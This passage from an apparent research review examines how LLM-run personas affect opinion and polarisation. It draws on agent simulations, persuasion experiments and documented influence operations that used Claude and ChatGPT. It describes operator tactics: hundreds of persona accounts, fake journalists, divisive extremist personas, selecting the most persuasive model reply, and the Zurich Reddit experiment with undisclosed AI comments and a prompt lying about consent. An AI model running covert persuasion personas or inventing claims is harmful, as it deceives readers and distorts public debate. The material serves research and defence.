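The researchers measured conformity as the correlation between how far a participant was from the others' average and how far they then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher in 11 of the 12 models, significantly so in eight, and reached 0.55 in one small Llama model. The other model, Qwen3 4B, showed no conformity.

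In seven of the nine models that could complete the last stage, the agents also chose to follow people whose views were further from their own than real participants did. These agents seem to have done the opposite of those that followed only their own party, but their setup was different. Proma and colleagues gave them only demographics and personality scores, with no list of loves and hates, and the agents chose whom to follow by people's opinions of one statement. Depending on what the persona contains, agents can apparently be too inclined to follow people like themselves or too willing to follow people who disagree with them.

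These differences affect studies of polarisation. Agents that yield to whoever is around them will make a mixed network look too harmonious, while agents with an exaggerated party identity will make a network look too divided. The two errors could offset each other, producing a realistic overall level of polarisation from agents that behave unrealistically.

Simulations sometimes predict what people do. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), co-written by researchers at Meta, showed 13,835 agents real posts from X and tested three ways of exposing them to more verified news. All three raised engagement with news, and moving it to the top of the feed worked best. The researchers could compare one method, adding more news to the feed, with a similar human experiment, where the effect went in the same direction with similar efficiency. This is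 encouraging, although the direction was easy to guess, since people can only engage with news that they see.

A test of feeds on real users is harder to reconcile with the simulations. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*, researchers compared two algorithms on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 American election. The one that rewarded engagement made users think the country was more polarised, while the one that held back extreme users reduced divisive content. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulations, changing the feed had little effect, but they measured who followed whom rather than what users believed about the other side, so both results could be right.

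### Simulated influence campaigns

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds an operator, which none of these simulations had. The team includes Schroeder and Cha, who had warned of AI swarms. It wants to help researchers and defenders study whole campaigns, because single posts and accounts may look ordinary. The software records which posts reach which simulated users and what happens to those users' views afterwards.

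The main experiments had 10,000 simulated civilians. In one set of runs, only the civilians used the platform. In a matching set, 1,000 accounts run by the campaign joined them. The researchers subtracted the change in views without the campaign from the change with it, and averaged the difference over 13 matched pairs of runs.

| Aim of the campaign | Shift in the intended direction (scale of 0 to 10) |
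|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 |

About half the civilians had recorded interactions with the campaign's accounts, yet even the largest shift in views was only about 3% of the scale. The campaign against institutions also widened the spread of civilians' views by about a fifth, even though it pushed everyone in the same direction, probably because it reached or moved some civilians much more than others. A campaign that aims for a new consensus could therefore leave a population more divided, at least for a while.

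The sizes of these shifts do not show how persuasive a real campaign would be, and Olejnik and colleagues are clear that they are not estimating this. A model judged each post that reached a civilian, and a formula the researchers had fixed in advance converted that judgment into a change of view. A formula that assigned a larger change to each post would have made every shift larger. The results do show that researchers can run such a campaign at this scale and trace each change back to the posts that caused it.

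### Poor models of people, possible models of bots

The simulations are weak evidence about human polarisation. A few sentences in a persona can separate the parties almost completely or bring them closer together, and agents revise their opinions differently from the people they represent. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point. Researchers can still use a simulation to identify a possible mechanism, such as the link between reposting and following, and then look for it among people.

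The same results may be better evidence about synthetic personas. An account run by a model is much like an agent in these experiments, since in both cases a model follows a persona prompt when choosing what to post and whom to follow. If deployed personas behave the same way, those with strong party feelings in their private instructions would stay almost entirely on their own side, however mild their public profiles looked. Those with vaguer instructions would tend to drift towards neutral positions, the people around them or the model's default leaning. This is an inference, because none of these studies followed the accounts of a real political campaign.

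Platforms where AI agents post on their own offer some support for the simulation findings. Hashemi and Macy, in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed a year of activity on Chirper.ai, covering 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents. As in human networks, the agents tended to connect with similar agents and to influence one another. On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of the upvotes, according to research cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). Upvotes there were distributed even more unequally than reposts in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation.

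*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a finding that agents on Moltbook reciprocate far less than users of Reddit or Bluesky, and seem mainly to broadcast. Agents that rarely answer each other would have less opportunity to converge than agents programmed to debate in a simulation. An operator could also correct drifting personas by rewriting their instructions, which the researchers in most of these simulations deliberately did not do. A persona on a town forum would also spend much of its time among people, who may ignore it, argue back or realize it is an AI.

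## Experiments with human participants

Researchers have participants read a model's arguments or talk to a model, then compare their opinions with those of a control group. Most of these experiments involve one model and one person. A few, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, expose a person to several artificial personas at once, which is closer to what an operator of synthetic personas would do.

### Whether a partisan voice helps

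People tend to listen more to someone who seems similar to them, so a persona that sounds like the reader's own party might persuade better than a neutral voice. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to test this on 4,955 Americans. GPT-4 wrote messages for and against three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that American elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. In some messages it adopted the language and beliefs of one party without naming the party, and in others it played no role. Political consultants wrote another set of messages.

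Writing messages in the voice of the reader's own party added little to their persuasive effect. Compared with plain GPT-4 messages, they moved people 1.2 points further on a 100-point scale when arguing for a claim and 1.3 points less when arguing against one. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Messages in the voice of the reader's own party did move people further than messages in the other party's voice in two cases, by 4.3 points on the claim that elections are rigged and by 3.7 points when arguing against vaccine mandates.

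Participants correctly identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time, so many may not have noticed that the speaker was supposed to be on their side. An account with a name, a biography and a year of posts would make its politics much clearer. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that GPT-4 roughly matched the consultants on left-leaning positions and sometimes beat them on right-leaning ones, by up to 6.7 points. An operator may therefore gain more from the model's writing than from the persona.

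### Conversations about policies and candidates

Two studies published in Science and Nature in 2025 replaced the single message with a conversation. Hackenburg also led the larger one, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers told each model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, people who chatted with a model moved an average of 9.4 points towards its side, or 15.2 points if they had initially disagreed with it.

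Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted people's views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them about three points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or roughly three to four points.

In the Nature study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, that the chats shifted participants' candidate preferences by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the shift remained after a month. The chats had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on existing supporters. According to Nature Asia, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade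 them, so the experiment did not test impersonation.

When Lin's team ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. People probably hold firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about a policy they have seldom discussed. Opinions about a carbon tax may fall somewhere in between.

Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which they say shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The units differ, though. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 will still vote for the opponent.

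### Facts and falsehoods

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values. The most effective strategy, providing plenty of facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Lin's team also found that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success.

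In the British conversations, 81% of the models' claims were mostly accurate, but the figure for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions stressed information. The researchers estimated that a model with all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. In Lin's experiments, models made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates than when they supported left-leaning ones, across several countries and models.

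The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the British team told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Perhaps a model that has to produce two dozen factual claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

Tailoring messages to participants made little difference. In the British study, giving the models information about the participant added 0.4 points to a baseline of 8.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction. This conflicts with the British result, but a smaller study could easily miss a three-point difference.

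An operator doesn't need a huge model to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 persuasive conversations, and an operator would first have to collect similar data.

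All these effects depend on people staying in the conversation. Participants had to send only two messages to earn their fee, and most sent more, but they had already signed up for a study. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political discussions with an AI outside a study. People who come across a persona in a forum thread would more often spend only the few seconds it takes to read its comment.

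### When persuasion divides people

Both studies measured movement towards a position the researchers had chosen. Whether this polarises a population depends on who hears which argument. Suppose supporters of a carbon tax average 70 out of 100 and opponents average 30. A conversation moves people who disagree with the model 15 points towards its position, and moves people who agree with it 4 points further in their own direction. These numbers are invented but close to the British averages.

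| Who hears what | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Everyone hears the case for the tax | 74 | 45 | 29 |
| Each side hears its own case | 74 | 26 | 48 |
| Each side hears the other's case | 55 | 45 | 10 |

Equally persuasive models narrow the gap in two of these cases and widen it in one. The widening is the smallest of the three changes, because people who already agree don't move much. It is therefore harder for an operator to drive the two sides apart on policy than to win them over. This conclusion doesn't cover how much the two sides dislike each other.

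In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured polarisation directly. They recruited 4,088 Americans and asked three quarters of them to discuss a policy topic with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. The rest chatted about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone. The study used 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, voting and chatbot behaviour.

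The researchers chose those proposals because other Americans had already debated them in deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. They answer the same questions before and after this process. The table compares the changes in opinion on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Deliberative polls | Conversations with a model |
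|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinions (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

On average, the models moved people's opinions in similar directions to the deliberative polls. The six models also had similar effects, despite their makers' different reputations. The gap between the parties hardly changed, though Hewitt and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. The spread of opinions grew slightly after people talked to a model, but the difference from the travel group could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

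The gap between conservatives and progressives did not widen, which is some evidence against the worry that an open assistant will drive them apart by telling each what they want to hear. The test was weak, however, because it covered a single ten-minute conversation, and half of the 12 topics were about chatbots, on which party loyalty probably matters less. Deliberative polls may reduce the gap because participants meet people who disagree with them, which doesn't happen when someone talks to a chatbot alone.

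Hewitt and colleagues measured ideological polarisation, not how people felt about the other party or how extreme they thought it was. The Bluesky feed experiment measured perceived polarisation, but its participants read ordinary posts from the network.

### Outnumbered by agents

A single chatbot can supply arguments, but it can't give the impression that most people hold a view. Several recent experiments therefore used more than one synthetic persona, although none of them measured polarisation.

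Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put each of 127 people from Britain and the United States in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. Participants discussed one factual statement and one question of values, such as a policy preference. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two were supportive. For a third group, the two supportive agents changed sides one after the other, until all three disagreed with the participant.

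On factual statements, unanimous opposition changed opinions the most and the fastest, and participants quickly became more confident. A lone dissenter produced the smallest and slowest changes. On questions of values, the shifts were smaller and less consistent. Agents might therefore find it hard to change people's minds about whether to tax carbon, which is partly a question of values. A group of agents might be better at changing people's beliefs about how many of their neighbours support the tax, since that is a factual question.

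The main measure counted movement in either direction, including away from the agents. When the researchers accounted for direction, the difference between unanimous and gradually growing opposition was borderline (p = 0.052). Some participants hardened their views because the agents sounded repetitive or scripted and seemed to be acting together. Others dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and thought the dissenter was more independent. These participants reasoned much like the reader who suspects that one operator wrote all ten comments about the carbon tax. Lee and Lee do not specify what participants knew about the agents, but the remarks about scripts suggest that at least some thought of them as machines.

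### The agent that gives in

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) studied how people respond when an AI agent appears to change its mind. In Japan, 480 people discussed healthy eating, a non-political topic, with an agent that tried to persuade them to improve their habits. In three of the four conditions, a second agent joined the discussion, and the first agent tried to persuade it too. The screen labelled the second agent a "dialogue agent" rather than a person. It began by raising doubts, then either gave in at the third exchange or held out to the end. Before the discussion, some participants had a friendly five-turn chat with it about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

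The following table shows how much further attitudes moved, on a five-point scale, than they did with an agent that held out.

| Condition | Extra change |
|---|---|
| Second agent gives in, after a friendly chat | 0.63 |
| No second agent | 0.36 |
| Second agent gives in, no friendly chat | 0.20 |
| Second agent holds out, after a friendly chat | 0 |

Participants' acceptance jumped when the second agent gave in. By the end, though, they had not moved significantly further than people who faced the persuader alone, and without the friendly chat they had moved slightly less. The paper's title therefore overstates the effect of the converted agent. The clearer result is that a second agent that holds out protects people from persuasion, which fits the slow changes Lee and Lee saw when only one agent disagreed with the participant. In a real thread, the holdout could be a neighbour who keeps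 objecting.

The friendly chat also made a significant difference, of about 0.4 points, when the agent later gave in. This modestly supports the idea that a persona that has spent a year making friends in a gardening group will have more influence than a stranger. The first questionnaire asked how people ate and the second asked how they would like to eat, so part of the change in all the scores is the difference between habits and intentions.

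### Agents that argue with each other

In *Shaping Opinion* (Rodriguez-Vega, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), audiences watched a live debate on AI policy between three AI personas: a social advocate, a legislator who favoured rules and an industry optimist. The personas appeared on screen as coloured shapes, so nobody could mistake them for people. A human moderator introduced the session and kept time. The audiences were 120 students aged 14 to 17 and, at a separate event, 25 adults attending a policy session.

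Afterwards, 38% of the students chose a different priority for governing AI. As many students moved towards strict limits as moved away from them, so support for that option did not change. The researchers describe the result as "cognitive destabilization", but they had no control group, and some people change their answer when asked the same question twice. A control group that watched three people make the same arguments would have shown whether the artificial voices mattered.

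Many of the adults thought AI could manipulate beliefs, but 91% agreed that the debate was more truthful than similar debates between real people. However, they did not see a human debate for comparison and may have been thinking of politicians on television. Rodriguez-Vega and colleagues treat the adult group as a pilot.

### Human pressure and machine reasons

Whether a voice seems human may affect the kind of influence it has. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia non-political moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group joined a video call with six actors, who posed as fellow participants and all gave the same unusual answer. The real participants answered aloud after hearing several of the actors. Other participants heard a single robotic voice, which they believed belonged to an autonomous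 AI, though a researcher was playing recordings. In one version the voice gave only its answer, and in another it added a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

Answers without reasons had much less influence than the human majority. With reasons added, the AI voice had nearly as much influence as the human majority, and the remaining difference was not significant. With only about 40 people per group, this does not show that the two were equally influential.

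Participants also recorded each answer on a private form. In the group with human actors, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from their written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group with the AI that gave reasons and under 1% with the other AI. People evidently went along with the human majority much more in public than in private, which is the kind of effect the spiral of silence predicts. They seem to feel little of that pressure from an openly artificial voice.

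Venerina and colleagues infer that an AI's reasoning may change people's moral judgments more deeply and for longer. But they didn't follow up with participants, and the human actors never gave reasons, so reasons from a person might have worked just as well. The experiment also didn't test a crowd of artificial voices that people take for human and that can give reasons, the combination that would interest an operator most. Such a crowd might have both kinds of influence.

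### Groups in which anyone might be an AI

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, used a non-political game that came closer to the uncertainty of a forum, because the players were anonymous and people had to guess which partners were AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs of players described the same abstract shape in writing, then saw each other's descriptions and a score for how similar they were. The researchers varied the share of agents and measured how similar the group's descriptions were at the end.

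| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

Groups with a few agents settled on the humans' descriptions, such as "a sitting rabbit", while groups with a large majority of agents settled on the agents' vocabulary of triangles and squares. In groups between these extremes, neither side fully adapted to the other, and agreement was lower.

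The agents had influence because they started with similar phrasing and changed it less than people did. Nobody had told them to push a description. People at first resisted descriptions they thought came from an AI, then gradually gave way. Many personas running on the same model could influence a forum's language in a similar way, even if the operator never planned it.

The exact pattern is less certain than it appears in the table. The statistics are consistent with a single group of 24 players for each share, and one group may by luck settle on a shared description more easily than another. When Chen and colleagues repeated the 33.3% condition with a weaker model, similarity rose to 0.73, so the disruption also depends on the model. Describing a shape also doesn't involve anyone's principles, and people would probably resist more if the agents were pushing a position on a carbon tax.

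### The University of Zurich's test on Reddit

The best-known experiment with undisclosed personas took place on Reddit's forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post opinions on political and many other subjects and invite others to argue against them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on the forum. The accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

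Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft paper, the Zurich team reported that the models' comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. For some comments, the team first used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from their earlier posts. Comments that used these guesses did about as well as generic ones, which fits the small effect of tailoring in the British conversations.

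The researchers had not asked the forum's users or moderators for consent, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. In one prompt, they falsely told the model that the users had agreed to take part. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

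The team's figures therefore never went through the normal checks. Outside researchers can't examine how the team selected posts, which comments it left out or how it calculated the human rate. The setting also favours persuasion, because people who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments. A delta records only what someone says in public soon after the exchange, so it doesn't show what they believe a month later.

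Even if the figures are right, they measure persuasion by individual accounts, not by a crowd posing as a majority. They don't show polarisation either. The comments argued against the view the poster had expressed, so a successful one moved the poster away from it. On a political topic, that might have brought the two sides slightly closer together.

### Students as operators

*On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes Capture the Narrative, a four-week contest in which 108 student teams from 18 Australian universities tried to swing a fictional presidential election on a purpose-built social network. The contest reversed the usual roles, as people ran the bots and the 4,000 voters were AI characters with their own opinions and party leanings. It therefore offers no evidence about how real voters react, but it does show what people do when they have the tools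 and a reason to use them.

Each team could run up to 40 bots. Together the bots produced 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the network and roughly 2,300 per team per day. Half of the respondents to the post-contest survey said building a bot had been easy, but most of the students had a technical background, and those without programming experience struggled.

Of the 42 students who described a plan before the contest started, five intended to divide the electorate by stirring up conflict, for example with extremist personas that would make the other side look unreasonable. Others planned to build trust with moderate personas or reliable-looking news outlets before introducing their message. Researchers fear that real operators will use these same tactics.

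Taking part did not make students more confident that they could spot bots, but it did seem to make deception trouble them less. Before the contest, students tended to agree that they would feel guilt or regret about spreading misinformation. Afterwards, they were typically neutral or mildly disagreed. However, only 83 students answered the second survey, compared with 256 for the first, and lying to fictional voters may have seemed harmless. The same students' stated views on whether such work is acceptable hardly changed.

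The contest also rewarded likes and reposts. Seven students said they had dropped plans for subtle influence and turned to spam once they saw that volume scored better. A real operator would have the same incentive if their employer counted posts and likes rather than changed minds.

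## Influence operations observed on real platforms

The public usually learns about influence operations from an AI company that has found the operators among its customers, or from researchers who have noticed odd accounts on a platform. The company can read the instructions an operator gave its model but often can't tell who saw the results. Researchers usually have to guess who ran the accounts, because they work from the posts and their public engagement counts.

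### A hundred personas for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operator that sold political influence as a service. It used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with a persona and a set political alignment. Claude wrote the comments and decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a real person's post, depending on what the client wanted. The clients came from several countries, none of them the United States. Anthropic did not name them, but its full report on the operation describes some of their themes, including energy security for European audiences, criticism of European regulation, the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, and political figures in Kenya. Anthropic thought the messages looked like those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm a link.

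The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, or hundreds per persona. That figure seems to count the personas' own actions, so it may include likes that the recipients never noticed. No post went viral, but the operator wanted long-term contact instead and promoted moderate views, a little like the quiet bots whose beliefs spread furthest in Keijzer and Mäs's simulation. Such posts deceive readers about who is speaking, but moderate opinions are unlikely to drive two camps apart.

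Anthropic banned the operator, which may have already lost access to OpenAI's models and kept going. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic exposed that year, apparently this one, to an actor OpenAI had caught in 2024.

### 686 conservatives on X

A larger network backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024), who direct Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, traced at least 686 of its accounts. Many had profile pictures of Trump, Christian symbols or traditional families. Between January and September 2024, the accounts posted more than 130,000 times, always in reply to other users. They also took sides in five Senate races and one House race, opposed a World Health Organization treaty on pandemics and supported a voter ID law in North Carolina. Many posts were only about sport, probably as camouflage.

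The posts drew only 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts, and most of the accounts' few followers seemed to be fake. But readers of a popular post can see replies from accounts with no followers, and a typical reply got several dozen views. At 40 views each, 130,000 posts would get about 5 million views, including views of non-political posts, such as those about baseball.

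Linvill and Warren compare the posts to yard signs, which show little except that somebody supports a candidate. The posts were mostly opinions and seldom outright falsehoods, so a fact-checker would have had little to correct. The network tried to make one side look bigger than it was. Its accounts never answered replies, so they were far from being a swarm.

The network opposed one candidate in each of two Republican primaries, with over 1,200 posts about a Senate seat in Ohio and over 2,800 about a House seat in Arizona. Both candidates won. The posts may still have had some effect, since nobody knows what the margins would have been without them, but many of the people who saw them probably lived outside the two states. Linvill and Warren thought the network was too elaborate to be the work of a lone enthusiast and its targets were odd choices for a foreign state. They considered it possible,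 and perhaps likely, that a domestic campaign ran it.

Reply networks remained active after the election. Alethea's *PromptPasta* describes one that, from January 2025, praised members of the new Trump administration, especially the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt. The praise alone does not prove that officials arranged it. The Insider reported 123,000 replies and 4.7 million views, or about 38 views per reply, for what may be the same network.

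### Seven journalists and a think tank

The two operations in OpenAI's October 2026 report used far fewer invented people and achieved more. In the Iranian one, seven fake journalists placed articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, most of them focused on international affairs (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). Linvill said the copy "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to run it (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). According to The Straits Times, the network posted more after war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026. It also wrote social media comments that presented Iran as the victim, accused the Americans of aggression and warned that Israel was unreliable (i24NEWS, 2026, *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists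 to place articles*). OpenAI thought the operation resembled a commercial firm for hire and did not say who was behind it.

The Russian operation centred on one persona, Mia Clark, the supposed head of the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre's public work was on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its unwitting local staff produced most of what it published. The operators made fake leaked documents with ChatGPT and spread fake recordings, mainly to discredit Ukraine. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government publicly denied the claim.

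OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, with higher scores for material that spreads to more platforms and further into public life. Most operations get a 1 or a 2. The Iranian one got a 4 and the Russian one a 5, largely because they reached real news outlets or provoked fact-checks and official denials. These outcomes show that editors and officials noticed the material, but not that readers believed it. Johnson notes that the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions. Still, eight invented people who relied on the reputations of real outlets and researchers affected news coverage more than 686 accounts that replied to strangers.

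In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described another front of this kind. It reports that OpenAI banned accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. The posts criticised Ukraine and the European Union and advertised the institute's "sovereignty index", which praises Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute disputed press coverage of the case but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

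None of these cases shows what the model contributed, because nobody observed the same operation without one. Wack and colleagues (2025) came closer by comparing a state-backed propaganda campaign's output before and after it adopted AI. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), the campaign produced more articles after the change, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. More money or staff could also have raised the output, and an experiment can miss a small loss of credibility. The credibility result fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that GPT-4 argued roughly as well as political consultants. However, it concerns only what people think of articles they are shown, and most propaganda articles never reach readers.

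### The elections of 2026

Drozdiak (2026) reports in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that, before the vote on 3 November 2026, people familiar with US intelligence considered Russia the most aggressive foreign power in online campaigns around the midterms. China and Iran were also active. Foreign operators had used models to plan campaigns elsewhere, but it was unclear whether they were doing so for the midterms.

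On 20 October, a video appeared, probably generated by AI, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. An operator who gets a falsehood into a chatbot's answers doesn't need a persona, because voters hear it from an assistant they already use. The audience for such answers was limited, though, since only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for election information, according to a Pew survey cited by Bode and Groome (2026) in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*.

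Bode and Groome published their assessment two weeks after the vote, but it describes a meeting that researchers held a few days before the vote, so its findings can't include any effect on the result. Studying foreign campaigns had also become harder. Sources interviewed for *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. If fewer people are sharing what they find, a short list of known operations is weak evidence that few took place.

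Clemson's Media Forensics Hub studied how Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented news stories, targeted Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election. Storm-1516 relies largely on paid influencers rather than personas run by models, but it is also the subject of one of the more careful attempts to measure any campaign's reach. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents an interview in which Linvill and Warren explain the work.

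The campaign spread false stories about extravagant purchases by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife, such as a yacht and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier in the same post before, and anyone repeating the story had to use the word "Cartier", so the researchers could treat nearly all such posts as a result of the campaign. Across 11 stories between 2023 and 2025, an average of about 8% of all posts on X about Zelenskyy in the week after each story concerned the invented purchase.

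That is a large share for a fabricated story. But a keyword count includes posts that mock the story as well as posts by people who believe it. The researchers also chose stories that were already well documented, so less successful ones may be missing. Linvill argues that the campaign aims to change what people talk about, not what they believe. Politicians who read the conversation may then mistake it for public opinion.

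### Which side the personas took

Most of the documented operations backed a single side. The Clemson network supported Trump, the fake journalists' network supported Iran, and the accounts promoting the Burke Institute supported Russia. The service that Anthropic caught worked for clients with varied aims. It could have served opposing sides of the same dispute, but Anthropic did not report that it had.

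Evidence of personas stirring up both sides is thin. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* describes a 2024 operation that wrote commentary on candidates of both parties in the American presidential race. Most of its posts received few or no likes, shares or comments. Inflaming both camps would also take personas posing as furious partisans on each side, not just commentary on both candidates.

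Some operations targeted trust or voter turnout. The fake recording about La Paz's water backed no party, but it could have made people more afraid of their government at a tense moment. DW describes an account on X that posed as a disappointed Democrat who wasn't going to vote. A user exposed it by asking it for a poem. If such an account persuades anyone not to vote, it lowers turnout on one side without changing anyone's views on policy or the other party.

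None of these operations focused mainly on climate policy. The service that Anthropic caught pushed messages about energy security to Europeans, but as one theme among several. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. It also shows an AI-edited picture of a data centre that a probably fake account posted on X. Data centres have become part of the argument over energy, but one picture is hardly a campaign about it. The gap may arise because AI companies and universities concentrate on foreign states and elections. A domestic company that paid for personas to oppose a carbon tax might look like an ordinary marketing client.

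### What views and likes measure

Public counters show how often a platform displayed a post and how many accounts reacted. Two updates from OpenAI give figures for smaller operations. One describes an Iranian network called STORM-2035, whose personas posed as Latinos and praised Iran's military strength (OpenAI, 2025). The other covers "Newstop Africa", an outlet whose videos featured an AI newsreader (OpenAI, 2025).

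| Operation | Recorded reach |
|---|---|
| Pro-Trump replies, 2024 | Several dozen views for a typical post, one like or repost per 23 posts |
| Pro-administration replies, 2025 | 38 views per reply on average |
| Iranian personas posing as Latinos | 150–350 views for a typical post, no likes, shares or comments |
| Newstop Africa on YouTube | 5,100 views per video on average, no sign that anyone re-shared them |

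These counts could overstate or understate the personas' influence. Other bots may supply some of the views and likes, and people who like a political post mostly agreed with it already. But someone can also scroll past 20 replies in favour of a candidate and come away thinking that the candidate is popular, while adding only 20 views to the counts and no likes. If personas mainly affect what people believe others think, counting likes is the wrong way to measure their influence.

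Attitude change is the difference between what people think after seeing the posts and what they would have thought otherwise. No counter, such as a view count, measures the latter. The Clemson measure of Storm-1516 is better evidence than a view count because it has a baseline, but that baseline covers what people wrote about, not what they thought.

### Who gets caught

AI companies' reports cover a biased sample of influence operations because each company can only detect operators who use its own models. It cannot detect those who run an open-weight model on their own hardware. The Clemson network first used an OpenAI model, then switched to a less restricted one in June 2024, and its output rose markedly that month.

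Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that it "selected" its examples because they clearly illustrate emerging trends. That is a sensible way to warn people about new methods, but it doesn't show how common those methods are. A company has commercial reasons to look vigilant, and perhaps also to say that operations it missed for months had little effect.

Careless operators are easier to catch. The Russians behind the Social Research Center used ChatGPT for reports that discussed wages, hiring and firing, which helped OpenAI work out who controlled the center. Suppose companies catch 40 of 80 careless operations but only one of 20 careful ones. Readers of their reports would conclude that about 98% of operations are careless, when the true figure is 80%.

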